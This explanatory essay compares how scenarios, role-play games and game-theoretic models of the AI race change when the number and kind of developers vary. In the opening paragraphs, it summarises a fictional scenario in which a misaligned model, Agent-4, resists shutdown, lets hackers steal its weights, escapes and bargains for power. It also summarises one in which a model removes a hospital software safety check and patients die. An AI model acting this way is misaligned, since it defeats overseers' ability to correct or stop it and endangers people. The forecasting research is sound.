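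In the original's Slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain shuts it down without a struggle. In the new story, Agent-4 fights back. Aligning an AI with its developers' goals is also slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently, and AI systems are more influential as persuaders.

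Competition for customers pushes all three companies to release powerful models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update some software. The model removes a safety check to make the software run faster, and four patients die. Protests follow, and Congress requires developers to hand over their best models for security tests. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent.

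Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's security, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy forms an alliance with the model of the Chinese company DeepCent. The president has Agent-4 and the Elaris model test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. But copies escape from China and publish their own weights online, and more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start to use them. As war approaches, the AI systems negotiate. The two misaligned systems get three-quarters of outer space, and the aligned Elaris model gets the rest for the United States and its allies. To enforce this deal and a public arms control treaty, they design another AI, Consensus-1, an idea the author took from *AI 2027*.

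The author attributes three effects to a close race between several companies. Each company is more reluctant to slow down, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The companies also release powerful models sooner to raise money, which alerts the public and the government and probably makes people safer. Finally, their models differ more from one another, which makes it more likely both that somebody builds an aligned one and that somebody builds a misaligned one. The author can't say whether that variety helps on balance.

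Stronger competition makes little difference in the story, because OpenBrain was already using only 3 per cent of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027* and had little left to cut. Early release and variety matter more, but variety helps partly because Elaris succeeds at alignment. The author admits that this success comes partly from the author's being more optimistic about the problem than the rest of the group.

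The two main changes also came together, so nobody can tell which of them produced the new events. Separating them would take four stories, and the group has written two:

| | One leading company | Three close companies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI accepts shutdown | *AI 2027*, Slowdown ending | Not written |
| The AI resists shutdown | Not written | The 2026 version |

For example, Agent-4 spreads to other governments because it resists shutdown, and it might have done so if OpenBrain had no close rival. Its resistance might also have mattered less if the president had not had the Elaris model to fall back on. The three smaller changes bring the total to five. Changing one thing at a time would take six stories, including the original, while covering every combination would take 32.

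The ending came out much like Slowdown, which surprised the author. Two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, ran into problems. The author could not say whether the similarity came from a lack of imagination or from "some genuinely interesting feature of reality". Competition might have improved the outcome and resistance worsened it, so that the two roughly cancelled out. The author chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war.

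NeuroMorph merges with Elaris in October 2027, and in November the president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to the merged company, which a government committee then oversees. The three-company race lasts about ten months, after which the story again has a single American project facing a Chinese one. This is probably a large part of why the endings match.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. But he took the story seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-play exercises.

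### Eight futures with one developer or several

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, varied the actors more systematically for the research organisation RAND. They combined two arrangements for developing AGI with four outcomes:

| | The US gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
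|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome. Their grid can't show this, because they filled in the outcomes for both arrangements themselves. Their evidence is a literature review and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, who regularly named centralisation as important. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and Pavel and colleagues admit that the scenarios may share those experts' blind spots.

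The grid is more useful for showing which conclusions hold when the arrangement changes. The United States can gain or lose power whether one developer leads or several do, so a forecaster can't predict which from the number of developers alone. The size of the advantage and who holds it do depend on the arrangement. With one leader, the United States or China could pull far ahead, while with several, power might pass to a coalition of countries or to non-state groups. The way development stops also differs, since a war ends it in the one-leader version.

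Even the coalition scenario depends on restricting access to chips and data. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and the United States comes out ahead because it and its allies impose these restrictions. If the restrictions failed, the same starting point could lead to Cold War 2 or The Wild Frontier. Actors that can block others, here the governments that control exports, may therefore matter more than the number of actors building AGI.

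Pavel and colleagues also note that their two dimensions are not independent. Export controls can concentrate development in a few hands, while cheaper training can spread it and make it harder for any one country to dominate. Anyone who moves a scenario from one row to the other therefore has to explain what caused the move, and that cause may itself change the outcome.

The approach comes from assumption-based planning, a RAND method that lists the assumptions a plan relies on and looks for signposts, events that would warn that an assumption is failing. A sharp fall in the cost of training a frontier model would be a good signpost for scenarios that assume one leader.

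### Games with different players

In a role-play game, several people decide what the actors do, so the result depends less on one writer's imagination. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran one such game, Intelligence Rising, 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) reports on these games, the largest published set about AI. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. On each turn they choose policies and assign their researchers, often in secret. If they build the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

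The results varied with who was racing. In most games, states raced through companies they funded or supported. In a large minority, they raced directly, often after nationalising a company. When both governments stayed out, American companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones but often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. When players portrayed national leaders more realistically, the race often led to last-minute negotiations, which usually failed.

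Some of these differences come from the rules. A US team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent Congress and the courts, so US teams nationalise less often partly because the designers expected them to. The three people who refereed the games had also designed them and helped write the paper, and they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games.

The designers added other teams in early games and found that these teams rarely affected the result. They concluded that anyone without advanced AI research, or the authority to govern it, had few actions available. But a blocking actor needs suitable actions, such as suing or refusing to lend. A 1970 game about nuclear power with teams only for reactor makers and governments would also have made local objectors look unimportant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend a larger game with many more actors.

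In RAND's games, players act as senior American officials. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of these simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. Typically, ten to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on a crisis that takes a new turn halfway through. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.

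This game changes the actor but keeps the events the same. Players who suspected China regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down computer networks. They considered these responses incompatible. Only a few measures made sense in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

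Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players facing the same actors could also give opposite advice. The players learned that China had begun a $200 billion state programme to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. How aggressive a response players wanted also depended on how much they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain, and for how long.

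| Game | Runs | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 a game, and 20 to 60 at five conferences |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 officials and analysts |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 a game in RAND's usual format |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists |
| RAND exercises on business and civil society | 5 | Number not published with the main findings |

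In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues describe the Viral Uplift games they ran, in which a pandemic starts when somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes another game RAND made, in which players took the parts of business and civil society leaders.

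Changing the players' roles produced different answers. In *Robot Insurgency*, the simulated officials wanted the government to be able to trace an attack, analyse an unfamiliar AI and shut down machines. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) used interviews and five exercises to identify what people outside government could do. Large customers, investors and insurers could refuse to deal with developers that take too few precautions. Unions, employers and community groups could help people whose jobs disappear. Most of the AI scenarios leave these actors out or mention them only as part of the public.

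RAND gave officials and business people different problems, so this isn't a fair test of whether they think differently. Smith and colleagues were better placed to compare types of player, because all four of their groups faced nearly the same scenario. All 11 players in the fourth game were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. But Smith and colleagues looked for concerns that the groups shared and did not compare the groups. With only one game of each kind, a comparison would have meant little anyway.

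Hundreds of games could be enough to show whether officials and business groups respond differently. If half of the groups of officials and a quarter of the business groups would recommend a pause in AI development, RAND would need about 55 to 60 games with each type of group, all using the same scenario, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each game counts as one observation, however many people play, because players in the same room influence each other.

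RAND has also had one group consider two arrangements, which removes the differences between players. In the workshop behind its *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, 12 business leaders, policymakers and technologists discussed two societies of 2045, one highly decentralised and the other less so. But both stories were about people flourishing with AI, so the workshop could not show which arrangement is more likely to turn out well. Richard Girven of RAND says its games aim for preparedness rather than prediction, and they are better suited to that purpose.

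### Mathematical models of a race

Actors are easier to change cleanly in a mathematical model than in a story, because the modeller can alter one number and leave the rest alone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman varied the number of teams racing to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

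Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e, the "enmity" between teams, runs from 0 to 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of a disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. If e is only 0.2, teams take full precautions whether there are two or five of them. The number of teams therefore matters only if they mind each other's success enough. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because winning then depends more on skill than on cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

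These teams could be states or firms, so the model varies the number of actors but not their kind. A forecaster who thinks two governments are more hostile to each other than two companies would have to represent that with e. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the model also leaves out what motivates teams to invest.

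Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If the benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model leaves out firms' tactics and assumes that countries direct development. In the game Intelligence Rising, American companies often deceived their government, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

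*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also has two main players, the United States and China, and starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both countries therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

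Root finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither country can do better by changing course alone. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. So does adding repeated rounds, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games because they can punish each other later. The outlook improves only when Root adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, which could give them a reason to limit the spread of the technology. The number of players is fixed, so the result doesn't show how a third country or an independent company would change the equilibrium.

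The stories, games and models differ on whether having more developers is dangerous, partly because they use different rules for what happens when some AI systems are safe and others are not. In the rewritten *AI 2027*, one aligned model gives people enough bargaining power to survive. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often finish together, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the safety of the winner's system matters.

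Suppose each developer independently has a 50 per cent chance of building a safe system. With three developers, the chance of a good outcome is 87.5 per cent if one safe system is enough, 12.5 per cent if all three must be safe, and 50 per cent if only the winner's system matters. With one developer, it is 50 per cent under every rule. Real developers share methods and staff, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the true differences would be smaller. But a writer who adds developers to a scenario has to choose one of these rules, and the choice can determine whether the added developers make a good outcome more or less likely.

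### Averaging over possible actors

A forecaster who does not know which actor will lead can estimate the result for each one and take a weighted average:

P(result) = sum over actors of P(actor leads) × P(result if that actor leads)

All the figures in this example are invented. They give the chance that AI development pauses for safety reasons under three possible leaders, with the weights that two forecasters might assign to them:

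| Leading actor | Chance of a pause | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One leading firm | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five firms | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overall chance of a pause | | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The forecasters agree about how each actor would behave, but the second thinks a pause is almost twice as likely because they disagree about who will lead. A scenario with only a state project would put the chance of a pause at 0.5, and one with only five firms would put it at 0.1. If the chances of a pause under the three actors were instead 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the same weights would give 0.23 and 0.27, and the forecasters' disagreement would hardly matter.

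Rewritten scenarios, games and models can help fill in the column for the chance of a pause, but they can't show which actor will lead. The weights for each actor have to come from other evidence, such as the cost of training, the law and governments' plans. Even 43 games in which states usually raced through companies would not make such a race more likely in reality, because the designers chose the teams.

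The invented probabilities could also be in the wrong order. A general pause seems harder with five firms, because all five have to agree. But a government can more easily stop one dangerous model when a competitor has a safe one to replace it. In the rewritten *AI 2027*, the president can shut down Agent-4 partly because the Elaris model is available.

The weights and the chances can also depend on a common cause. Suppose an AI accident frightens the public and leads the US government to take over the leading company. The same fear would make a pause more likely whoever owned the company. If a forecaster based the 0.5 for a state project on cases like this, that figure would overstate the effect of state ownership, and nationalising a company in calmer times would raise the chance of a pause by less than the table suggests.
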